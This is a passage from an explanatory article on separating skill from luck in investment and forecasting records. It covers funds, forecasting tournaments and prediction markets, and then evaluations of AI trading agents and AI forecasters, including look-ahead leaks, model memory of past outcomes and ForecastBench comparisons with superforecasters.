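The first manager adds $40 million a year at every fund size in the table. A manager with a 4% lead on a $50 million fund adds only $2 million a year, but would rank above the first manager at $4 billion if they were ranked by percentage return.

Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year compared with index funds that investors could have bought. Differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. Funds that collected more in fees tended to add more value later, which suggests that investors had some success finding skilled managers.

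Value added is noisy too. If the first manager's own picks have a tracking error of 6%, luck moves her gain by about $60 million in a typical year. By the record-length formula, she needs (2 × 60 ÷ 40)², or nine years, to reach a t-statistic of 2. She needed the same nine years when the fund was small, because indexing the extra money shrinks her lead and her tracking error by the same proportion. Luck also produces larger dollar gains and losses in a larger fund, so a $10 billion fund that is lucky by half a point appears to have added $50 million.

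The more important limit for a client is that it may not receive the value a skilled manager adds. The $4 billion fund's manager is highly skilled, but a pension fund that invests with her can expect only the index's return. To benefit from her skill, the pension fund would have to either find her before other investors do or negotiate a lower fee.

### Private equity

Private equity firms buy whole companies or back young ones, then try to sell them at a profit. A firm usually raises a fund of fixed size, invests it over about ten years, and raises another every few years. In *Private Equity Performance* (2005), Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar found that firms whose earlier fund had done well tended to do well with the next one, even after fees.

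Berk and Green's process is more limited here. Investors cannot add money to a successful fund once it has closed, and a firm can keep its next fund small by turning investors away. If the firm also does not raise its fees enough to take all of the extra return, the investors it admits keep some of it.

Part of the measured persistence is shared luck. Two funds that a firm raises three years apart overlap for many years, so they may hold some of the same companies and benefit from the same boom. In *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (2017), Arthur Korteweg and Morten Sorensen separated the effect of this overlap from lasting differences between firms. They estimated that expected returns after fees still differed by 7 to 8 percentage points a year between the top and bottom quartiles of firms. But each fund's result was so noisy that investors choosing a fund would struggle to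 identify the most skilled firms.

The date of the record also matters. Suppose a firm starts one fund in 2010 and seeks money for the next in 2014. A researcher who ranks the first fund by its final result in 2020 is using look-ahead, because an investor in 2014 could see only a few early sales and the firm's own estimates of the remaining companies' value.

Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson, Kaplan and Rüdiger Stucke examined this problem in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* Using funds' final results, they found persistence both before and after 2000. Using only what investors could see while the firm was raising money, they found little or no persistence among buyout funds, which buy established companies, but some among venture capital funds, which back young ones.

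### Hedge funds

Hedge funds can also turn away money before it reduces their advantage, but their records are harder to interpret. In *Multi-Period Performance Persistence Analysis of Hedge Funds* (2000), Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik found that performance persisted most strongly from one quarter to the next and less strongly from year to year.

Slow pricing can make a fund look like a steady winner without skill. Suppose a fund owns assets that rarely trade, and they gain 6% in one quarter. If the fund's estimates of their value catch up gradually, it may report 2% in each of three quarters, although it had only one good quarter. Most hedge funds also choose whether to report to databases and can stop when their results turn bad. Poor results then go missing from the data, as they do when closed funds are left out.

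Ravi Jagannathan, Alexey Malakhov and Dmitry Novikov (2010) tried to correct for both problems in *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?* by allowing for out-of-date prices and estimating how funds had performed after leaving the database. They still found persistence among the top funds but little among the poor ones, the reverse of Carhart's result for mutual funds. One possible reason is that investors leave bad hedge funds more readily.

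In all these markets, a skilled manager's edge shrinks as more money follows her, whereas a weather forecaster does not become less accurate when more people read her forecasts. If the forecaster's good results did not persist, crowding could not explain it, so the case for luck would be stronger than it is for the manager. The best forecasters in tournaments tend to stay near the top from one year to the next.

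## How many forecasts show a forecaster's skill

A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a year, so her record should become informative much sooner than a fund manager's. But each answer is very weak evidence of her skill. If she gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right, because such events fail to happen three times in ten. Measuring her skill requires a score that depends on how close her probabilities are to the true ones, because even a forecaster without knowledge can pass a calibration test.

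### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3²) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't.

Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster says q. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, splits her expected score into two parts:

expected score = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

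The term p(1 − p) is irreducible uncertainty and is the same for everyone who answers the question. The forecaster can reduce only the other term, (q − p)², which is her squared error. It is smallest when q equals p, so she gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

An analyst can't calculate this split from a record, unlike the earlier split into calibration and refinement, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real events. But it shows how little of a score depends on skill. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 50% and has an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.26, so an error of 10 percentage points makes her expected score only 4% worse. An error of 5 points makes it 1% worse.

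Luck has a much larger effect. The forecaster who says 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, so her score on each question has a standard deviation of 0.10, ten times the penalty for her error. Over 100 such questions, she will beat the perfect forecaster if the event happens more than 55 times, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads more than 55 times. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts the chance of this at about 16%. Over 400 questions, she needs more than 220 events, and the chance falls to about 2%.

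If a forecaster's probabilities are off by e on questions with even odds, her average penalty for the error is e². The standard deviation of her average score over N questions is e ÷ √N, so the penalty equals two standard deviations when N = 4 ÷ e².

| Typical error | Average penalty | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
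| 2 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 |

As with fund managers, these numbers of questions give only about a 50% chance of passing a test with a threshold of 2. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions.

Scores from different sets of questions are even harder to compare. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts the historical frequency every day scores 0.25. In a city where it rains one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09. A score of 0.12 would therefore be excellent in the first city, but in the second it would be worse than the score from forecasting the historical frequency. Dividing by the local baseline does not solve the problem, because it also rescales the differences that come from skill. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events. In a study of 6,761 expert forecasts, Nane and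 Cooke found that differences between the questions accounted for more of the variance than differences between the experts.

The date of a forecast also affects how hard it is. Someone who predicts in late May whether a bill will pass by June has more information than someone who predicted in January. Some tournaments average a forecaster's errors only over the days since her first answer, so she can improve her score by waiting for more news. A fair comparison uses forecasts made for the same questions on the same days.

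### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same question. Ana says a, Ben says b, and the outcome x is 0 or 1. The difference between their scores is

Ben's score − Ana's score = (b − x)² − (a − x)² = (b − a) × (a + b − 2x)

A positive result means that Ana did better. Only x is random, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than one half. In the formula, 2(b − a) multiplies x, so the standard deviation of the gap on one question is at most the difference between the two forecasts. Over N independent questions, it follows that

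standard deviation of the average gap ≤ δ ÷ √N

Here δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between Ana's and Ben's forecasts. A question on which they give the same forecast adds nothing to the gap. Much of their shared luck cancels, as the market's swings cancel when a client subtracts an index's return from a fund's.

Two forecasters can be compared even when the true probabilities are unknown. The irreducible uncertainty is the same for both, so the expected gap between their scores equals the gap between their squared errors relative to the true probabilities. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, show how to put a confidence interval around this gap. They applied the method to US National Weather Service forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009, comparing forecasts made between one and seven days ahead.

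For the gap to reach two standard deviations, the number of questions must be about

N = (2 × δ ÷ gap)²

If Ana and Ben typically differ by 10 points, so that δ is 0.1, the results are:

| Average gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 |
| 0.002 | 10,000 |

MacKay won a tournament by the smallest of these gaps, finishing 0.002 ahead of his head of department, who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. Members of his mathematics department gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss in all 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average score was 0.298, on a three-outcome version of the Brier score that gives 0.333 to someone who always assigns each outcome a probability of one third. It would take about 156 World Cups of this size to reach 10,000 matches. MacKay suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a winner needs a margin of more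 than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on whether the two forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana's typical error is 10 points and Ben's is 12. Their expected gap is 0.0144 − 0.01, or 0.0044. If their errors are unrelated, their forecasts typically differ by about 16 points, and showing that Ana is better takes about 5,000 questions. If they read the same evidence and usually err in the same direction, their forecasts might differ by only 5 points, and about 500 questions would be enough.

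All these figures are for events near even odds, where outcomes are noisiest. If the events have a 10% chance and the forecasts still differ by 10 percentage points, the noise is 40% lower and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 144 questions instead of 400.

### Why the most accurate forecaster may not win

Luck matters even more in a tournament with many contestants than in a comparison of two. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points gave forecasts that were too high or too low by 10 points, at random, on each question. The table gives the chance that the more accurate of two contestants gets the better score.

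| Error of the better forecaster | Rival 5 points worse | Rival 10 points worse | Rival 20 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 73% | 87% | 99% |
| 5 points | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 points | 78% | 92% | 99% |

Even with these odds, the winner of a large tournament may not be one of the most accurate contestants. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

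The best forecasters all make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score, as if they were one contestant. Those with errors of about 10 points score slightly worse on average, but their forecasts differ from one another. Because there are so many of them, a few will have erred mostly toward what actually happened.

Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions at even odds. A perfect forecaster always averages 0.25. A contestant who is off by 10 points averages 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and one who is off by 20 points averages 0.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. Among 300 contestants, a few will score about three standard deviations better than their own average. The winning score will therefore be about 0.23, which a perfect forecaster can never reach. The consultant's search through 1,000 fund managers had the same effect.

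The result depends heavily on having near-perfect forecasters in the contest. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, the more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, though the best still won less often than one might expect. With errors of 15 points or more, even the best forecasters vary enough to have lucky runs too.

Who wins also depends on how the contestants err. Aldous assumes that no contestant consistently forecasts too high or too low, and that contestants make their errors independently. He calls both assumptions unrealistic and considers the second more serious. When he made half the contestants consistently too high and half too low, those near the top in skill tended to win if events happened about as often as expected, and biased ones often won if they did not. Real forecasters also read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction,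 so 300 of them would produce far fewer distinct sets of forecasts than the simulated contestants did. The simulations show that a tournament can fail to identify its best forecasters, but not how often this happens in real tournaments.

Prizes for the top places make the problem worse, because contestants care about their rank instead of their expected score. Someone in third place near the end may state 100% when she believes 55%, since she needs a lucky gamble to finish first. A leader has an incentive to be cautious. MacKay protected his lead in the last few World Cup matches by submitting more cautious probabilities than he believed, which he found almost matched the bookmakers' odds. He recommends collecting all the forecasts before the first match.

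### What the superforecasters' records show

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from people who kept forecasting after researchers had selected them for their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each year it named the top 2% of its participants superforecasters and put them in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that these forecasters stayed highly accurate for two consecutive years, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

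If luck contributed to the superforecasters' first scores, their lead should have shrunk the next year. If half of the variance in scores came from skill, the top 2% would be about 2.4 standard deviations better than average in the year they were selected and about 1.2 in the next. A typical member of the group would still be ahead of nearly nine in ten forecasters. Mellers and colleagues write that the superforecasters defied this expected regression to the mean.

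Luck may have played little part in the selection, but the superforecasters may also have improved afterwards because they now worked with other top performers. Mellers and colleagues list this richer environment among four explanations for the superforecasters' accuracy, along with cognitive ability, skills specific to forecasting, and motivation. They call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". A researcher could separate the effect of elite teams from existing talent by randomly assigning half of the top performers to elite teams and the rest to ordinary ones. Without such an experiment, we can't attribute all of the superforecasters' later accuracy to talent identified by the first year's scores.

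Aldous also thinks that the project's reliance on tournament results deserves scrutiny. He adds that if selection found less talent than it seemed to, the case for the project's training methods would be stronger, because something other than selection must explain the accuracy. A client who only wants good forecasts can use the superforecasters either way, but the source of their accuracy matters to an organisation that plans to pick its own best forecasters and leave them working alone.

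Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend a similar procedure for anyone with enough resources, which is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

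This sounds more optimistic than Aldous's result, which also used 100 questions, but the two analyses have different aims. In his simulations, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points has a 92% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20 points. A hundred questions are therefore usually enough to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones, and an organiser choosing 60 people out of 3,000 can tolerate some mistakes. But 100 questions are far too few to determine which of the 60 is best.

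Himmelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that psychological traits such as intelligence help predict a forecaster's accuracy when the record is short, but that past accuracy becomes the stronger predictor as the forecaster answers more questions. Such traits change the base rate a client starts from, as a fund manager's training does.

### Scoring forecasts before the outcomes are known

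Much of the nine months is spent waiting for events to happen, so researchers have looked for faster ways to find good forecasters. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2025) addresses this problem. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) had earlier examined how to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. A scorer can use a substitute that is available immediately, such as the average forecast of the other participants.

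*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that chance in the outcomes adds measurement error to any estimate of skill. Using the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome removes that error, in addition to giving a faster score. The proxy score is the squared distance between a forecaster's forecast and the crowd's. Suppose the crowd says 50% on a question whose true probability is 50%. A forecaster who says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.01, and one who says 50% gets 0. This difference is visible on the first question, but it would take about 400 outcomes to establish.

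But the method can mislead when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd says 50% when the true chance is 70%. A well-informed forecaster who says 70% gets a proxy score of 0.04, while someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Judged by actual outcomes, the well-informed forecaster would have the better expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.25. If the crowd's errors were unrelated to those of the people being scored, they would add the same amount to everyone's expected proxy score and leave the ranking unchanged. But people who read the same news tend to share errors, so proxy scores favour forecasters who think like the crowd and can miss the few who are better informed.

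### Why 1,000 questions may count as 48

Adding questions is another way to measure skill sooner, but it helps less if one event can decide many of them. Suppose Ana is consistently more pessimistic than Ben about the economy. She will beat him on questions about unemployment, house prices, bankruptcies and tax revenue if there is a recession, and lose to him on most of them if there isn't, so a hundred such questions would mostly test who was right about the recession.

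The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. Suppose each of n score gaps has a standard deviation of s, and every pair of gaps has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the questions were independent, the variance would be s² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

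With 1,000 questions and a correlation of only 0.02, this is 1,000 ÷ 20.98, or about 48.

| Questions asked | Correlation 0.001 | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 34 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 48 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 50 | 10 |

However many questions Ana and Ben answer, the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. A correlation of 0.02 looks negligible between any two questions, but 1,000 questions form almost 500,000 pairs. (The firm with 36 traders had the same problem. With a correlation of 0.1, its traders counted as eight.)

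If Ana's and Ben's forecasts typically differ by 10 points, 1,000 independent questions are enough to detect a gap of about 0.006 between their scores. If the questions are correlated and carry only as much information as 48 independent ones, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.03. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take 400 independent questions, but no number of these correlated questions would be enough.

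Correlation matters when it is between the score gaps rather than the outcomes. If Ana is more pessimistic than Ben about jobs but more optimistic about house prices, a recession helps her on some questions and hurts her on others. The outcomes still move together, but much of the effect on the score gap cancels out. Correlation is most harmful when one forecaster consistently leans one way, such as expecting more change than her rival in every country and market.

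An analyst can guard against this by averaging the score gap over all the questions that one event could have decided, then treating each average as a single result. Asking about unrelated subjects and different years also helps. At a correlation of 0.02, going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 raises the effective number from 48 to 50. Keeping 1,000 questions but choosing more varied ones, so that the correlation falls to 0.01, raises it to 91.

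### Prediction-market traders

Some forecasters have a record of profits and losses instead of scores. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of about 50%. A trader whose probabilities are more accurate than the prices makes money on average if the difference is large enough to cover her costs.

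Suppose a trader buys contracts at 50 cents when the true chance is 55%. Her expected profit is 5 cents a contract, and its standard deviation is about 50 cents. If every contract concerns a different, unrelated event, the record-length formula gives

(2 × 50 ÷ 5)² = 400 contracts

If trading costs take 2 cents, her expected profit is 3 cents, and she needs about 1,100 contracts to show that she makes money after costs. A small advantage in accuracy may yield no profit. MacKay's lead over the bookmakers' odds was smaller than the margin bookmakers build into their prices, so he could not have profited from it even if it had come from skill.

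A trader's profits are linked exactly to the likelihood ratios used earlier to compare forecasters. MacKay describes Kelly betting, a rule for choosing the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, a bettor who believes her chance of winning is p stakes the fraction 2p − 1 of her money. If p is 80%, she stakes 60%, which multiplies her money by 1.6 when she wins and by 0.4 when she loses. These are also the multipliers in the likelihood ratio between a forecaster who says 80% and a rival who says 50%. The forecaster who was right on 16 of 20 days, for a ratio of about 47 to 1, would have turned $1 into about $47 by betting this way.

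If market prices equal the true probabilities, a trader has at most a one in twenty chance of turning $1 into $20, the same as a fund manager without skill. A Kelly bettor with a true 55% chance of winning even-odds bets would typically need about 600 bets to reach $20. But the one in twenty limit applies to a trader chosen before the results are known. Among 10,000 traders without skill, as many as 500 could reach twentyfold growth by luck, and if skill were rare, these lucky traders would largely fill a leaderboard of the most profitable accounts.

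A track record is also less informative when one bet is much larger than the rest. Suppose a trader puts half of her money on one election and 1% on each of 50 unrelated events. If she has the same edge per dollar on every bet, her total profit is about as informative as the profit from four bets of equal size. That total depends mostly on the election, even if the other 50 bets are better evidence of her judgment.

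A researcher could use the same method as for funds to test whether traders' profits persist, but would have to use unrelated events in the two periods and count thousands of people who backed the same winning candidate as roughly one result. Profits can also recur for reasons other than good forecasting. A trader may react to news a few seconds before others do, or earn the difference between buying and selling prices by offering to trade with anyone. These skills could produce profits year after year, but they wouldn't help a client who wants to know how likely an event is. To test whether the trader forecasts better than the market, the client can record both sets of probabilities at fixed times and compare their Brier scores, as with Ana and Ben.

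## The records of AI traders and AI forecasters so far

Researchers and companies have let language models trade stocks and forecast events, and their results raise the same question of skill or luck as a fund manager's. Language models also introduce two new problems. A model tested on past data may have been trained on text that includes the outcomes, and the same model can make different decisions each time it runs.

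### Live trading tests that last weeks

A trading agent is a program that sends prices and news to a language model, asks it what to buy and sell, and passes the orders to a broker or a simulator. Letting it trade on live prices rules out look-ahead, because the model can't have seen what happens next. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on US stocks and on contracts from Polymarket, a prediction market. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on stocks and cryptocurrencies from 13 April to 13 May 2026.

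These tests are far too short to detect a realistic edge. With the pension fund manager's tracking error of 6%, an agent would need an alpha of about 30% a year to reach a t-statistic of 2 in 50 days, and more than 40% a year to reach it in 30 days. In each of four versions of the agent, Zhao and colleagues counted between 19 and 29 times that one model overtook another in total return. Five models form only ten pairs, so some pairs changed order more than once.

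In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) credited their AI agents with "genuine reasoning ability" after two months of live trading. One agent returned 41% trading Tesla shares, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 6.47. But Tesla rose 47% in those two months, and simply holding the shares gave a ratio of 6.00. By Lo's formula, an annualized ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.5, so the gap between 6.47 and 6.00 is no evidence of skill.

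The study also combined four agent designs with five models and four assets, which allows up to 80 records. The best of 80 independent records without skill would have a ratio of about 6 on average. These records were not independent, because the agents all traded the same four assets, but a ratio of 6 is less impressive after two months than after ten years.

### News that arrives too early

Backtests, in which the agent trades on past data, can cover more time than live trading, and researchers can rerun the same days for each new model. But backtests are vulnerable to look-ahead. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much one common form of it can change a backtest's results.

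Suppose a company publishes strong results at 16:05 in New York, five minutes after the stock market closes. A researcher who matches headlines to prices by date will pair this headline with the 16:00 closing price. In the backtest, the agent reads the news and buys at that price, which no real trader could have done. By the time the market opens the next morning, the price has usually moved.

Wang tested a trading rule on headlines from 2026, buying a stock for one day after the company beat expectations or raised its outlook and betting against it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. The difference came mainly from 178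 headlines published after the close, whose average result fell from a gain of 103.0 basis points to a loss of 8.3.

A check for look-ahead can miss it. Wang's check replays an agent's recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future has leaked in. The first version used fixed days, but the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day. In the 2026 runs, none of the fixed days was a decision day, and the check missed three of the four kinds of leak Wang had planted. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks. A client told that a backtest passed a look-ahead check should therefore ask whether the check could have found a leak.

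### Models that remember the test period

Correct timing doesn't help if the model's training data already covers the period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training data ends, the correlation was only 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.55).

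Memory varied widely between models. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Models also remember the answers to old forecasting questions. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models about 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved between January 2023 and January 2025. They gave 1 point for the right outcome with accurate supporting facts and half a point if the outcome was right but the facts contained errors. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subject, so a backtest on those questions would partly measure memory.

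In Wang's experiments, the models did not seem to profit from what they remembered. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs, matched by model, period and seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). One run in each pair showed real company names and dates, and the other disguised both. The runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also had more exposure to the market. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts of stock moves were no better with the real names. But another agent might make better use of its memory, so researchers can't assume that such memory is harmless.

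Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff prevents it from relying on memory of the outcomes, but it makes the record short. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, which leaves about four and a half months of Wang's last test period. Each new model starts again with almost no record of this kind, so a client must choose between a long record that memory may have inflated and a short one that may reflect luck.

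### No significant alpha in 91 runs

Wang's main experiment covered six models and three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, when prices mostly rose. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies at a time. The table gives average total returns from the runs with disguised names.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
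|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

In 2022, every model beat the index by more than 10 points. The agents held only 44% of their money in stocks that year, so they lost less when stocks fell. A client who saw only those results might be impressed, but the agents were not good at timing their moves in and out of stocks. In 2020, they had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

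Wang fitted a factor regression to each of 91 runs, some with real names and some with disguised names. No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to the market and to styles such as growth and momentum accounted for 78% of the return.

A single run can't say much about alpha, because a run of about a year has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. By the record-length formula, an agent with an alpha of 2% a year would need

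(2 × 7.2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 52 years

to reach a t-statistic of 2, and about twice as long for an 80% chance of passing. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would pass in only about one year-long run in ten. The lack of significant results in individual runs is therefore weak evidence against a modest edge.

The average over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group probably had little or no useful alpha. The interval is calculated as if results for each combination of model and period were independent. Models trading in the same market may share luck, as mutual funds do, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

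Wang also examined the agents' 9,101 individual buys and sells. Over the next five trading days, these decisions trailed the index by 0.10% on average, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang then replaced each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The stocks they sold went on to beat the index by 0.32%.

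Active agents preferred stocks with good news, but reading the news did not measurably improve their returns. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving them headlines about the wrong company made no significant difference either.

These results don't cover the strongest systems. Wang tested mostly small and mid-size models, each with one general prompt and without tools or long-term memory. The agents traded only very large companies, whose prices adjust quickly to news. An agent with a more capable model, its own data or a faster news feed might do better, but its builder would still have to show an alpha.

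### Running the same model twice

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may buy different stocks when given the same prices and news again. Wang found that two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

If the returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points means a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A researcher would need about 42 runs of each model to tell apart two models whose true averages differ by 2 points in the same period. A seller who ran one model 20 times and published only the best run could expect to show a return about 8.6 points above the model's average.

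Averaging many runs removes the luck in the model's own choices, but not the luck of the period. A thousand runs over 2026 would show precisely how a model trades in 2026, but the average result would still depend on whether the stocks it tends to pick happened to rise that year. The researcher would have to test the model on other years to learn how it trades in them. A human manager's decade can't be rerun, so nobody knows how much of her record depends on decisions she could easily have made differently.

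### Likely parity with superforecasters

Forecasters' results are less noisy than traders', and their questions more often resolve independently of one another. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test, AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half of the questions are based on data series, asking for example whether a share price will be higher on a given date, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

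The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, built by Cassi AI. It was 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

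A high p-value means that the data can't distinguish two forecasters, who may still differ in skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, gives figures that let us estimate how large the difference might be. On market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market price's, and Cassi's was 0.0220 better. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. Cassi could be better by almost 0.03 or worse by about 0.02, and either gap would matter to a client.

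The uncertainty is large partly because the human sample is small. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, yet market questions make up half of the overall score. The AI systems answered later questions, so the two groups' forecasts can't be compared on the same events. ForecastBench instead adjusts scores for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the score that the market price would have received.

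This adjustment is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters did better against the market when its price was close to 50%, and that the humans' questions had a different mix of prices. Correcting for this hardly changed the superforecasters' result. Nobody can correct in the same way for changes in the markets since 2024. The market is harder for the AI systems to beat than it was for the superforecasters if prices have become more accurate since then, and easier if they have become less accurate.

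Before the July claim, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had raised several objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Some repeat the caveats about old human forecasts and different questions. Good Judgment also argues that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. This objection applies less to market questions, though Cassi's lead on those is well within the range of luck.

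Another objection is selection, since developers keep submitting new systems and, as a superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment warned, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Chance would explain a single system reaching the superforecasters' level well. It is a less convincing explanation when systems from several companies come close at once, unless their success has a shared cause, such as copying the same market prices.

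The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which could test people and current AI systems on the same questions. It does not appear to have published results by early December. Even that round may not show who is better, because detecting a gap of 0.005 in Brier score could take about 1,600 independent questions, as with Ana and Ben.

Parity on these questions may not extend to other kinds either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an article from November 2026, mentions an earlier test of conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. AI systems at the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

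### Beating the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, people and AI systems could see a recent market price before answering. A forecaster who copies that price will score well without knowing anything about the event. Dominus therefore asked who did better than the price.

Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Many entries are older or simpler models, so the 442 poor results are weak evidence about the best systems. The entries also had little room to beat the market, since half of the questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%.

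Weaker AI forecasters get most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

Dominus says that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the statistical test used a later price. Forecasters saw a price that was ten days old by the time their forecasts were due. The test compared their forecasts with the price on the due date, which was more accurate by about 0.008 in Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the later price is the right reference because systems with tools can look up the latest price. But using it makes the test harder than Dominus's statement implies. Against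 the older price, Cassi's lead would grow from 0.022 to about 0.030, or roughly 3.3 standard errors, which is still below the 3.7 or so that a Bonferroni correction for 527 entries would require.

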